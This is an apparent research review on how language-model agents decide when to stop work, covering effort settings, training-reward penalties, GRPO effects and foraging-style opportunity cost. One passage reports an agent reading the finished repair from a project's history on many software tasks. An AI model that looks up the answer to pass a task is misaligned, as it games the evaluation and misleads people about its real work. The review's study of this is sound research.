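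Later studies make it less likely that the correlation is an accident of the original problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people to choose the better of two explanations for a short sequence of events, using 160 items in all. Longer items could both take people longer to read and lead models to write more, so Arthur controlled for length, which alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. The remaining correlations between tokens and response times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 in seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special reasoning training, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. Its result did not differ significantly from DeepSeek-R1's, so the correlation may not depend much on that training.

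*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from response times. Its 1,854 human participants and six models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The choice is harder when both posts contain the same slur, because the slur no longer distinguishes them. People took 31% longer over these pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The correlation between the two measures was 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but rose to 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs. An agent quits partway through a single run, where the token count is a much noisier measure of effort than it is in these averages.

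Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes the correlation by running two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting, while the correlation across tasks was about 0.89 at every level. Hu and Wang infer that training fixes how these models distribute their reasoning. But the setting changed the number of tokens only a little, and hardly at all in arithmetic, so there was little reason to expect the correlation to change. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems is better evidence. The models wrote more tokens for the harder versions, such as those with a third number to add, in 47 of 48 comparisons, which would be surprising if they wrote a standard amount for every sum.

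### Demand without avoidance

These studies show that people and models respond similarly to demand, which is how much work a problem requires. Effort cost also requires avoidance, meaning that the work makes the task less attractive to whoever is choosing. Suppose a task needs T tokens and each token has a decision cost of c points for the agent, so that

E = c × T

The correlation between T and human response times would be the same whether c were large, zero, or negative because the agent favoured longer tasks. Response times have the same limitation in people, since someone may spend an hour on a chess problem because she enjoys it.

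Humans and reasoning models found similar puzzles demanding in the data from de Varda and colleagues, but they seem to have differed in when they stopped. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed those data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, partly because some people stopped after only a few changes to the grid. Models showed the opposite pattern, with longer reasoning in failed attempts. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this result compares different models, not repeated runs of the same model. On a relational reasoning task, the direction of the effect in models depended on the analysis.

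### Spending at higher effort settings

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on two sets of exam-style questions and two sets of agent tasks. Because higher settings often solve more tasks, which could justify higher spending, they looked separately at the tasks a model had solved at every setting. Even on these, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol repaired software, its average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

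Sun and colleagues compare the effort setting to a fixed multiplier on computation, whereas Hu and Wang describe it as a ceiling. Raising a ceiling should make no difference on tasks the model already finishes well below it. The ceiling description fits the arithmetic results for GPT-OSS, but not the rising costs on tasks that newer models could already solve at low effort. The setting probably works differently in different models.

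The number of tokens a model uses at a given effort setting also depends on the task. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort averaged 34.8 turns and about 4,000 thinking tokens on hard repairs, but only 6 turns and almost no thinking on simple ones. For Claude Opus 5, the cost per solved task rose from $0.75 at low effort to $3.62 at the highest setting tested.

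Counting only reasoning tokens can also be misleading about how much work an agent does. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-luna used no reasoning tokens. But on tasks it solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

An agent that minimised effort would not use extra tokens on a task if it knew that a shorter method would work. But the agents in these experiments could not be sure of this, and Sun and colleagues found that higher effort settings led them to check their work more. Suppose a task is worth 100 points and the agent has a 95% chance of success after 5,000 tokens. Another 10,000 tokens of checking would raise this to 98%, adding 3 points to the expected score. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the decision cost is below 0.3 points per thousand tokens. If the decision cost is 1 point per thousand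 tokens at low effort and 0.1 at high effort, the agent should check its work only at high effort.

The results therefore count against a strong dislike of tokens that stays the same at every setting. They are compatible with an effort cost that falls as the setting rises, and also with no effort cost at all. One further result is awkward for the idea that agents mainly try to save work. In some of the software tasks, the project's history contained the finished repair. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest setting. Looking up the answer can save a lot of work, but the agent did it more when it was spending more. (It may also have been more likely to find the repair because it searched more.)

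### Choosing the easier task

To test whether people avoid effort, psychologists let them choose between tasks. In a task that Kool, McGuire and colleagues introduced in 2010, people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks require simple judgments about numbers, but one requires switching between two kinds of judgment much more often. People tend to favour the deck with fewer switches, even though it offers no greater reward.

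To run this test on an agent, an experimenter needs two kinds of task that earn the same credit and that the agent solves equally often, but one kind should take perhaps three times as many tokens as the other. The agent should first do several of each, so that its history shows what they involve, and then make a series of choices and carry them out. The experimenter should vary the names and order of the options, since models often favour an option because of its position. Having the agent choose tasks for another agent would also help. If it picks the shorter task just as often for the other agent, the choice may reflect a general view about which task is sensible rather than avoidance of its own work.

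Few experiments on language models come close to this. The closest is in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had 20 models choose between a list of items and another twice as long, then complete the list they chose. Three kinds of item were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. When the amount of output was the same, models usually chose the shorter list more often for tedious items than for creative ones. This difference was greater in more capable models, and more capable reasoning models were also more likely to choose the longer list of creative items. An effort cost that is the same for every token can't explain this pattern.

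Wang and colleagues call the pattern tedium aversion, but the chance of success could explain some of it. Only the tedious items had right answers. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99.5% of the time would have a 67% chance of getting a list of 80 completely right, but only a 45% chance with a list of 160. A model trained to give correct answers could choose the shorter list for this reason, even if it had no aversion to the extra work. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so we can't say whether people would have avoided the same lists more or less than the model did.

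Other studies are further from the human test. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose one of two tasks as if they were going to do it, but recorded only the choice. Anthropic compared preferences across 3,600 invented tasks, and a summary of the results, *Task Preferences*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. This suggests the model favours hard tasks, or at least avoids them less than other models do. But a hard task may be more useful or interesting, so a preference for it doesn't show that tokens have no effort cost.

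### Paying for a harder task

The second method for measuring effort in people is effort discounting, which Westbrook and colleagues used to put a price on cognitive effort. The experimenter adjusts the payment for an easy task until the person chooses it about as often as a hard one.

For an agent, the main difficulty is finding a suitable reward. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave models from three companies the tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, and found that promising a reward made no systematic difference to accuracy. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to motivate models with outcomes the models preferred and found no reliable effect on performance. A promise of money might still influence which task a model chooses, but the model may then be imitating what a person would say about money. A better choice would be the kind of score that the agent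 was rewarded for in training. Before using it, the experimenter should check that the agent chooses the higher score when two tasks are otherwise identical.

The test would then offer 10 points, for example, for completing a hard task and a varying number for an easy one. If the agent were indifferent between them when the easy task offered 8 points, the effort cost would appear to be 2 points. But if the agent completed the hard task only 80% of the time and the easy one every time, both options would be worth 8 points on average, and the effort cost would be zero. The experimenter therefore has to measure the success rates first or use only tasks that the agent reliably completes. No published experiment on a language-model agent appears to have measured effort cost this way.

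## Reading the cost of effort from the training reward

If nobody has measured an agent's effort cost from its choices, the reward used in training may suggest what it is. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so a perfectly trained agent would maximise its expected reward. In its quitting rule, V would be the reward for success, E whatever the reward formula subtracts for further work, and O the reward for stopping. Real training is imperfect, and its tasks may differ from the ones the agent meets later, so experimenters still have to test the formula's prediction about when the agent will quit.

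In most of the examples below, success earns 1 and stopping without success earns 0.

### Penalties for every step

A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount c for every turn, whether or not the rollout succeeds. If the next turn has a chance p of completing the task, taking it changes the expected reward by p − c. If c is 0.02 and p is 0.01, another turn changes the expected reward by −0.01, so the agent should quit. If p is instead 0.05, the change is +0.03, so it should continue.

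The same answer holds over a longer run if the chance of success stays constant. An agent that keeps going until it succeeds needs 1/p turns on average, so its expected reward is 1 − c/p, which is 0.6 when p is 0.05 and −1 when p is 0.01. More often, the chance falls as attempts fail, and the agent should stop once the chance falls to 2%, unless the expected gain from a longer plan still exceeds its total penalty.

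Published rewards often tie the penalty to a budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared ten such rewards. They trained two small Qwen3.5 models, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out errands in simulated apps. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw the remainder after every turn. One of the rewards, which they credit to the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, is

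reward = R − min(1, C/2)

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and C is the agent's spending divided by its budget. With a budget of 25 turns, each turn costs 0.02 until the agent has spent twice its budget. With a budget of 10 turns, each one costs 0.05. If the harness ends every rollout at twice the budget, an agent with a steady 3% chance per turn should therefore continue under the larger budget and quit under the smaller one. Without that limit, turns beyond twice the budget are free, which can make it worth continuing even under the smaller budget.

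Other developers penalize only the later part of a rollout. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a search agent with no penalty for the first K rounds of searching and a penalty that grew linearly after that. Suppose K is 20 and each later round adds a penalty of 0.02. An agent with a 1% chance of success per round should stop after round 20, because round 21 adds a penalty without improving its chance of success per round.

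Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, made the free allowance depend on the task. They trained four models to use tools from 20 services, including banking, email and a calendar. Their reward includes

efficiency = −0.5 × max(0, n − B)/B

with a weight of 0.15. Here n is the number of tool calls and B is one and a half times the number in a reference solution, rounded up. For a task with four reference calls, B is 6, and each call beyond the sixth costs 0.15 × 0.5/6 = 0.0125. Completing one of four required steps earns at least 0.125. Another call is therefore worth making if it has about a 10% chance of completing a missing step. (The real threshold is somewhat higher, because a bad call also lowers two other parts of the reward that average over all calls.) The penalty applies to failed rollouts as well, so it gives a stuck agent a reason to stop.

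### Rewards that only scale success

A reward can instead make slow successes worth less while leaving every failure at 0. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, used a reward of this kind to discourage unnecessary tool calls:

reward = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(n − m))] × R

R is the accuracy of the answer, n is the number of tool calls, and m is the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the same question. β sets the strength of the penalty, and d is the share of rollouts that failed, so the penalty is weaker on harder questions. A badly formatted rollout gets −1, but a well-formatted rollout that fails gets 0 regardless of how many calls it made.

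An agent with a 1% chance of success should continue, because continuing earns slightly more than 0 on average and stopping earns exactly 0. The same is true at 0.1%. This kind of reward discourages slow success but gives the agent no reason to abandon a failing task.

It can still make an agent answer too soon. Suppose β is 0.2 and a quarter of the rollouts on a question fail. After m calls, the agent could answer with a 60% chance of being right, or make three more calls and raise the chance to 70%. A correct answer after those calls would earn only 0.66, so the expected reward is 0.46 for continuing and 0.60 for answering now. If seven-eighths of the rollouts had failed, a correct answer after three more calls would earn 0.94, and the expected reward for continuing would be 0.66, making the calls worthwhile.

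On four sets of knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Chen and colleagues averaged 2.08 tool calls per question, compared with 2.87 after standard training. Its average F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the reference, was higher, at 51.6 compared with 46.8. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also made some rollouts run without tools and changed how much individual tokens counted. The model made only two or three calls per question, so these results provide little evidence about persistence on long tasks.

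### Discounting

In many reinforcement learning problems, a reward loses value the later it arrives. Each turn of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. People often suppose that discounting makes an agent give up on long tasks, but on its own it can't. If each turn has a chance p of success, continuing until success is worth

Σₙ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹γⁿ = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 0.50. With γ = 0.9 it falls to 0.08, which is still more than 0. If stopping earns no reward, it is never better than continuing with a chance of reward, however steep the discounting. Discounting matters when the agent has another way to earn a reward. If stopping earned a reward of 0.1, the agent should continue when γ = 0.99 and stop when γ = 0.9.

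Discounting can even favour delay when an agent has no chance of success. If every failure earns −1 and γ = 0.99, admitting failure now gives a discounted return of −1, while admitting it 50 turns later gives −0.61.

Lamb and colleagues did not discount at all, so any pressure to finish early in their experiments came from the budgets and penalties.

### Penalties near a limit

DAPO, an older method that its developers tested on mathematics problems, charges for length only near the maximum. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Training then adds a length term, which depends on the maximum length M and the width W of a window below it:

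| Length L | Added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Up to M − W | 0 |
| From M − W to M | (M − W − L)/W |
| Above M | −1 |

Suppose M is 20,000 tokens and W is 4,000. The first 16,000 tokens carry no penalty, and each thousand after that lowers the reward by 0.25. Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the reward by 2 points, so writing another thousand tokens inside the window is worthwhile only if it has at least a 12.5% chance of correcting the answer. Before the window, any chance is enough, so an agent trained this way has no reason to quit a difficult problem until it is close to the limit.

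A length reward can also compare each answer with the others written for the same question. In one such scheme, λ is 0.5 for the shortest answer and −0.5 for the longest, and falls linearly in between. Correct answers have λ added to their reward, and wrong ones have it added only when it is negative. If the answers range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a wrong answer receives no length penalty up to 6,000 tokens and a penalty of 0.125 for each thousand after that. The point at which further work starts to lower the reward therefore depends on how long the other attempts were, so the formula alone doesn't determine it.

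Lamb and colleagues adapted DAPO's penalty to stated budgets and compared it with alternatives. The formulas below use their definition of C. The last three columns give the reward for a failed rollout that has used 0.5, 1.5, or 3 times its budget.

| Reward | Formula | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | R − min(1, C/2) | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Adapted DAPO | R − ½ × (C − 1), with C − 1 kept between 0 and 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
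| Fixed penalty | R within budget; −1 over budget | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gate | R within budget; 0 over budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay | R within budget; R × e^(−2(C − 1)) over budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the gate and with exponential decay, a failed rollout earns 0 however much effort it uses, so giving up never earns more than continuing. With linear cost and adapted DAPO, the added penalty for another turn returns to zero once the agent has used twice its budget, while success is still worth 1 point. An agent that hasn't quit by then should therefore keep going as long as it has any chance of succeeding.

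Lamb and colleagues take the fixed penalty from the technical report on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By their account, its developers trained a separate expert for each effort level with a step-shaped reward, under which a rollout that exceeds its budget earns −1 even if it solves the task. They then combined the experts into one model. If this account is right, K3's effort setting selects among ways of working that the experts learned under different rewards. Kimi (2026) released K3 with maximum effort as the default and planned to add low and high modes later.

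The fixed penalty makes the last part of the budget risky. Suppose the next turn has a 10% chance of completing the task and a 20% chance of exceeding the budget. Under the gate, the turn adds 0.1 to the expected reward, so the agent should take it. Under the fixed penalty, the turn changes the expected reward by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent should stop while still within budget.

The results fit this prediction. Agents trained with the fixed penalty generally stayed within budget more often than the others, but their rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty made agents hesitate near the limit. Most of these comparisons used one training run per method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

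### When every rollout fails

A small penalty in the formula can have a large effect in training because of how common training methods compare rollouts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the outputs in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

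Suppose eight rollouts all fail and differ only in their length penalties, which run from 0.01 for the shortest to 0.08 for the longest. The mean reward is −0.045 and the standard deviation is about 0.023. The shortest rollout is 0.035 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.035/0.023, or about 1.5. This is higher than the advantage of a successful rollout in a group where half succeed. Making the penalties ten times smaller doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences from the mean.

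A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes a large difference here.

| Group of eight rollouts | Rollout | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four succeed, no penalties | A success | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All fail, penalties of 0.01 to 0.08 | The shortest | 1.5 | 0.035 |
| All fail, penalties of 0.001 to 0.008 | The shortest | 1.5 | 0.0035 |

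The shortest rollout may be short because the agent gave up and reported failure, in which case training makes giving up more likely on similar tasks. Groups without a single success come mostly from the hardest tasks. If each rollout has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time, compared with only 0.4% of the time if each has a 50% chance. A tiny step penalty could therefore teach an agent to quit quickly on the tasks it finds hardest.

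This conclusion is derived from the formula, and the evidence for it is indirect. Lamb and colleagues point out that when every rollout in a group fails and exceeds its budget, a fixed penalty cancels out because it applies to all of them. Only a penalty that grows with the excess still distinguishes them. They regard this as an advantage, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from such groups. The same signal would favour quitting early if that is the easiest way to reduce the excess.

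Their results give some evidence against a general habit of quitting hard tasks. The agents they trained with budget rewards generally spent more on tasks labelled hard in AppWorld than on easy ones. But those averages include successful rollouts, and an agent may sometimes succeed at a task labelled hard. They also used Dr. GRPO throughout, which removes the amplification.

The search agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* was trained under the main conditions for the problem: GRPO, eight rollouts per question and a penalty for long searches. But its developers first had the model try each question five times and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect attempts. This removes most questions the model has little chance of answering, but some groups can still consist entirely of failures. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, all eight rollouts will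 fail in 17% of groups. In those groups, the penalty would favour shorter failures only if some rollouts went beyond the penalty-free rounds.

GRPO also has a bias in the opposite direction. It averages over the tokens in each rollout, so a long failure receives a smaller correction per token than a short one. Lamb and colleagues explain that this can encourage longer failed responses. Without a length penalty, GRPO may therefore teach an agent to fail slowly, but adding the penalty may teach the agent to fail quickly instead. A reward like that of Chen and colleagues avoids encouraging quick failure, because eight well-formatted failures all earn 0 and none has an advantage over the others.

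Researchers could test the derivation directly by training the same model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using the same small step penalty, and comparing how soon each version gives up on tasks it never solves. If the derivation is right, the GRPO version should give up sooner, and making the penalty smaller should hardly change when that version gives up.

### Penalties that are too strong

A penalty can also stop an agent from learning to use its tools. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.05 and, early in training, raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points because the agent writes poor queries. Training then makes searches less common. With practice, a search might have raised the chance by 30 points, which would have far outweighed the penalty, but the agent now searches too rarely to get that practice.

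Chen and colleagues similarly argue that uniform penalties and hard limits on tool calls discourage useful calls on difficult questions. They say OTC, an earlier method for reducing tool use, has this weakness. Abdelaziz and colleagues gave their efficiency penalty a small weight, partly to avoid suppressing exploration early in training.

Another experiment removed the free allowance, so that every call beyond the reference number was penalized. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the model scored 29.0 with the full reward, 25.0 with no efficiency penalty and 22.4 with the stricter penalty. The stricter penalty also produced the lowest score of the three on a test of customer-service conversations, but the highest, by a small margin, on a third benchmark. The two low scores are what we would expect if the agent had learned to avoid useful calls. But the comparison gives only scores, so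 it does not establish that the agent called tools less often.

Limits on the length of training rollouts can do similar damage. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots, reports that a reward for brevity shortened outputs under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. But the 4,000-token limit substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, and the 16,000-token limit gave better results with only moderately longer outputs.

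### Price or habit

Suppose an agent trained with a step penalty of 0.02 gives up after fifteen failed attempts. It may be weighing the cost of another turn against the chance of success. Or it may have learned to stop after about fifteen failures, whatever another turn now costs. We call the first a price and the second a habit. Both produce the same behaviour when conditions match training, so we can't tell from the reward formula which one an agent has learned.

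If developers keep the penalty fixed and never mention it in the prompt, the agent can't learn how its behaviour should vary with the penalty. It can still learn that its chances of success fall after repeated errors, and so learn to stop at about the right time. But if the operator's costs later fall to zero, the agent's input won't change, so it will keep stopping at the same point.

An experimenter can test whether an agent weighs a penalty for effort or acts from habit by changing the stated penalty at deployment. The task should have a known chance of success on each attempt, such as a tool that returns the needed record 5% of the time. The experimenter tells the agent that success earns 1 point and that each call deducts 0, 0.02 or 0.10 points, and keeps the cap on calls the same. An agent that weighs the penalty should continue in the first two conditions and quit in the third. An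 agent acting from habit should make about the same number of calls in all three.

An agent that changes its behaviour when told of a high price might be weighing the price against the reward, or it might be treating any mention of a high price as an instruction to be brief. The experimenter can check by doubling both the price and the reward. This leaves the best choice unchanged, so an agent that weighs the two should behave as before, while one that reacts to the size of the price should stop sooner. The experiment also needs a neutral sentence as a control, like the one Nabi and colleagues used. Models responded unevenly in earlier experiments that told them the price of a tool call.

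The closest existing evidence comes from Lamb and colleagues, who changed the stated budget after training. Agents trained with budget rewards generally used more turns or tokens when the budget was larger. An agent trained only on task success saw the same budget information but spent about the same amount whatever the budget, which looks like a habit. The budget-trained agents also put more work into each turn when turns were tightly limited. Three of them made about 1.9 tool calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32, though these figures cover only rollouts that finished within budget, which may exaggerate the difference. The budget-trained agents also adjusted to budgets they had not seen in training and, without retraining, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. Learning a fixed length for each training budget would not explain that.

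The number of tool calls, by contrast, rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the stated limit. Agents trained in much the same way can therefore respond to a stated limit on one resource and largely ignore a limit on another.

Even the positive results don't show that the agents were weighing the cost of a turn. A smaller budget raises that cost in some of these rewards, but it also lowers the chance of finishing, so an agent may put more calls into each turn only because it would otherwise run out of turns. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to train agents with several stated costs per turn, then test them with new costs while keeping the budget fixed.

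## Finding the alternative when an agent has only one task

An agent may stop because the effort cost of another turn is too high, or because it has a better use for the turn. Only the second reason involves an opportunity cost, which requires an alternative. The puzzle solver has several alternatives, but the agent with the failing test may have none, because its user asked it only to repair one program.

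### Why people always have an alternative

A person with only one task can still have an alternative to it. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort during simulated workdays, explains the model of Kurzban and colleagues with the example of daydreaming. Daydreaming is immediately rewarding, and a person can start at any moment by taking some attention off the task. A demanding task leaves less attention for daydreaming than an easy one, so it has a higher opportunity cost, even in an empty room. The person could also use that attention for any of their other goals.

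A language model does no computing between requests, so a task doesn't interrupt any other activity. During a run, its goals come from the prompt and from its training, and a prompt with a single task may leave it with no other goal to pursue. The provider can also run many copies of the model in parallel, so a user with a second program to repair can start a second agent without stopping the first.

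Parallel copies matter because opportunity cost includes only what an agent gives up by continuing. Suppose the second repair is worth 50 points. A programmer working alone has to postpone it while she works on the first, and she may never get to it. If a second copy of the agent is already doing it, the first copy gives up none of those points by continuing. An agent whose computing had no other use would have no opportunity cost, however long it worked.

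Copies can still compete for hardware, an account's usage limit or the operator's money. When they do, an agent that continues its task leaves less for other uses, but the loss may fall on someone other than the agent.

### Whose alternative it is

An alternative gives the agent an opportunity cost only if the agent must give it up to continue the task and its value affects the agent's choices. The candidate alternatives differ on both conditions.

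| Alternative | Whose opportunity cost | Can the agent act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another approach to the same task | The agent's, if the budget can't cover both approaches | Yes |
| Other tasks on the same budget | The agent's if they count towards its score, otherwise the operator's | Yes, if it can see them and switch |
| Reporting failure | Mainly the user's, who is waiting; also the agent's if its training rewarded such reports | Yes, if the harness accepts a final answer |
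| Leaving the conversation | The agent's, if whatever follows is worth anything in its choices | Only with a tool or signal for leaving |
| The operator's other uses of the computing power | The operator's | Only if someone tells it about them |

An agent fixing a failing test may need to rewrite a function rather than make another small edit. Suppose it has 20,000 tokens left. Each small edit uses 2,000 tokens and has a 3% chance of success, while rewriting the function uses all 20,000 and has a 30% chance. Ten small edits would have about a 26% chance in total, so the agent should rewrite the function. Even one edit would leave too few tokens for the rewrite, so the edit has an opportunity cost. With 22,000 tokens, the agent could try one edit and still rewrite the function, so the edit would have no opportunity cost.

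*BOSS* (2026) treats every answer to a question as a choice of this kind. After each attempt, the system can return its current answer, generate another, or spend the remaining tokens comparing the answers it has. *PORA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that reason before each action, where long reasoning leaves less for later steps. A controller chooses a short or long allowance for the model to work within, so the opportunity cost directly affects only the controller's choice. Competition between approaches gives an agent a reason to change its method, but not to abandon the task.

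Other tasks can provide that reason. If an agent has one budget for repairing ten programs, using more of it on the first leaves less for the tenth. But a system outside the model may again make the comparison, as Wan and colleagues' allocator does.

Reporting failure is an unusual alternative, because the agent can usually do it after the next attempt just as well as now. Let F be the value of a failure report now, F′ its value after one more attempt, V the value of success, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attempt is worth making when

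p × (V − F′) > F − F′

The right-hand side is the value the report loses if the agent delays it. Suppose success is worth 100 points, a report is worth 10, and p is 2%. If the report keeps its value, the attempt gains 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 points and loses nothing. Now suppose the user is waiting to pass the repair to a colleague, and the delay lowers the report's value to 8. The attempt gains 0.02 × 92 = 1.84 points but loses 2, so the agent should report now. A hidden cap also lowers F′, since the harness may end the run before the agent reports anything.

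These values affect the agent only if its training gave failure reports some credit. If it earned 0 for both reporting failure and running out of turns, F and F′ are zero. Lin and colleagues asked agents partway through a task how many more tokens they needed, and allowed the answer "impossible". This is useful for measuring p, but an agent could consider a task impossible and still have no incentive to stop.

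The operator's other uses of the computing power are the hardest for the agent to take into account. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week. Suppose ten agents share an account with a limit on tokens per minute. A hopeless attempt by one agent slows down the other nine when the account is at its limit, but not when it is at half its limit. If the stuck agent receives the same text in both cases, it can't respond to the difference, but the operator can, by stopping the agent or telling it that others are waiting.

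### One stuck task with and without an alternative

Whether an agent should keep trying a stuck task or stop depends on what else it could do with its remaining tokens. Suppose it has 20,000 tokens left. Each further attempt at the stuck task takes 5,000 tokens and has a 2% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. A new task takes 10,000 tokens and has a 50% chance of success. All tasks are worth the same.

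| Task | Chance of success | Tokens | Successes per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 2% | 5,000 | 0.004 |
| Fresh | 50% | 10,000 | 0.05 |

First suppose that the tasks share the budget and there are plenty of fresh ones. Another attempt at the stuck task gains 0.02 successes on average, while the same tokens would gain 0.25 on fresh tasks. The agent should leave, as a forager should leave a patch when the patch's current rate of gain falls below the average. Four more attempts at the stuck task have only a 7.8% chance of success, and they use as many tokens as two fresh tasks, which would bring one success on average. The agent should stay only if the stuck task is worth more than 12.5 times as much as a fresh one.

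Suppose the agent's only task is the one it is stuck on, and leftover tokens are worthless. Stopping gains it nothing, while four more attempts give it a 7.8% chance of success. The agent should use all its remaining tokens if further work has no effort cost and a failure report has no value.

If there is only one fresh task, the agent can use 10,000 tokens on the stuck task and still have enough left for the fresh one. Using another 5,000 would leave too few. The opportunity cost of an attempt can therefore rise from zero to the fresh task's 50% chance of success between one attempt and the next.

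The operator could also give the fresh tasks to other copies, each with its own budget. The stuck agent would then be back in the single-task case, even though good tasks exist. If success is worth 100 points, another attempt earns 0.4 points per thousand tokens. An operator who values saving a thousand tokens at more than 0.4 points would want the agent to stop. But unless the agent also counts those savings when it chooses, its best decision is still to continue.

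### Foraging agents that learned to leave

Artificial agents can learn to leave at sensible times when their training includes an alternative. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch, rather than from language models. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, put an agent in a simulated world with two patches. The reward on its nth step inside a patch was

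r(n) = (1/30)e^(−0.01n)

and steps outside the patches earned nothing. When the agent entered one patch, the other returned to its full value. Each patch darkened as its reward fell, so the agent could see how much the next step would earn.

Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve agents and tested them with the patches at four different distances from each other. On average, the agents left a patch after 122 steps and then spent 58 steps travelling to the other one. They stayed 9.6 steps longer for each additional metre between the patches. The marginal value theorem also predicts that agents will stay longer when the alternative takes longer to reach.

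The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimal leaving time, mostly because of discounting. In the theorem, a reward has the same value whenever it arrives, but these agents learned from a return that discounted later rewards. Discounting favours staying because the current patch gives rewards immediately, while the next one gives them only after a journey. Agents that discounted the future less left closer to the theorem's optimal time. When Wispinski and colleagues included discounting in the calculation of the best leaving time, the average difference fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. With twelve agents, the test could have missed a small error, but the agents were clearly much closer to optimal than the first comparison suggested.

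Discounting future rewards favours stopping when a language-model agent can get immediate credit for reporting failure. But if stopping leads to another long task, discounting favours continuing the current one, as long as it might earn credit soon.

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) asked whether predicting what will happen next helps an agent. They built a similar two-patch task in a flat game world and trained agents with three methods. DreamerV2 learns a world model, which predicts how the surroundings and rewards will change, and uses it to simulate the results of its actions. PPO and R2D2 learn from experience without such a model.

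The DreamerV2 agent left close to the optimal time given by the theorem, though it tended to stay slightly too long in at least three of the four layouts. The PPO agent stayed far too long, and on average it stayed longest in the layout where it should have left soonest. R2D2 did not learn the task.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to the world model, but their experiment can't establish this because the three methods differ in many other ways and nobody tuned their settings for this task. The agents trained by Wispinski and colleagues had no explicit world model, yet their leaving times were close to the best possible once the calculation included discounting. An agent can evidently learn when to leave without a world model, though having one may make this easier to learn.

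Both experiments gave the agents thousands of chances to leave a patch and find out what came next. A language-model agent trained on one task at a time doesn't get this practice. Its training may teach it when to give up, but not how to compare the current task with the next one.

### Several tasks under one budget

Language models seem much less sensitive to alternatives than the foraging agents were. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see all the questions and their point values from the start, and could skip questions, return to them or answer them in any order.

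The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between a question's position and the order in which the models worked on it averaged 0.68. They spent fewer tokens on later questions, especially in long exams, where the correlation between position and tokens reached −0.48. When questions were worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, the point values made almost no difference. The correlation between value and tokens was 0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. An agent that weighed its alternatives would have put more work into a 15-point question than into a 1-point question of the same difficulty.

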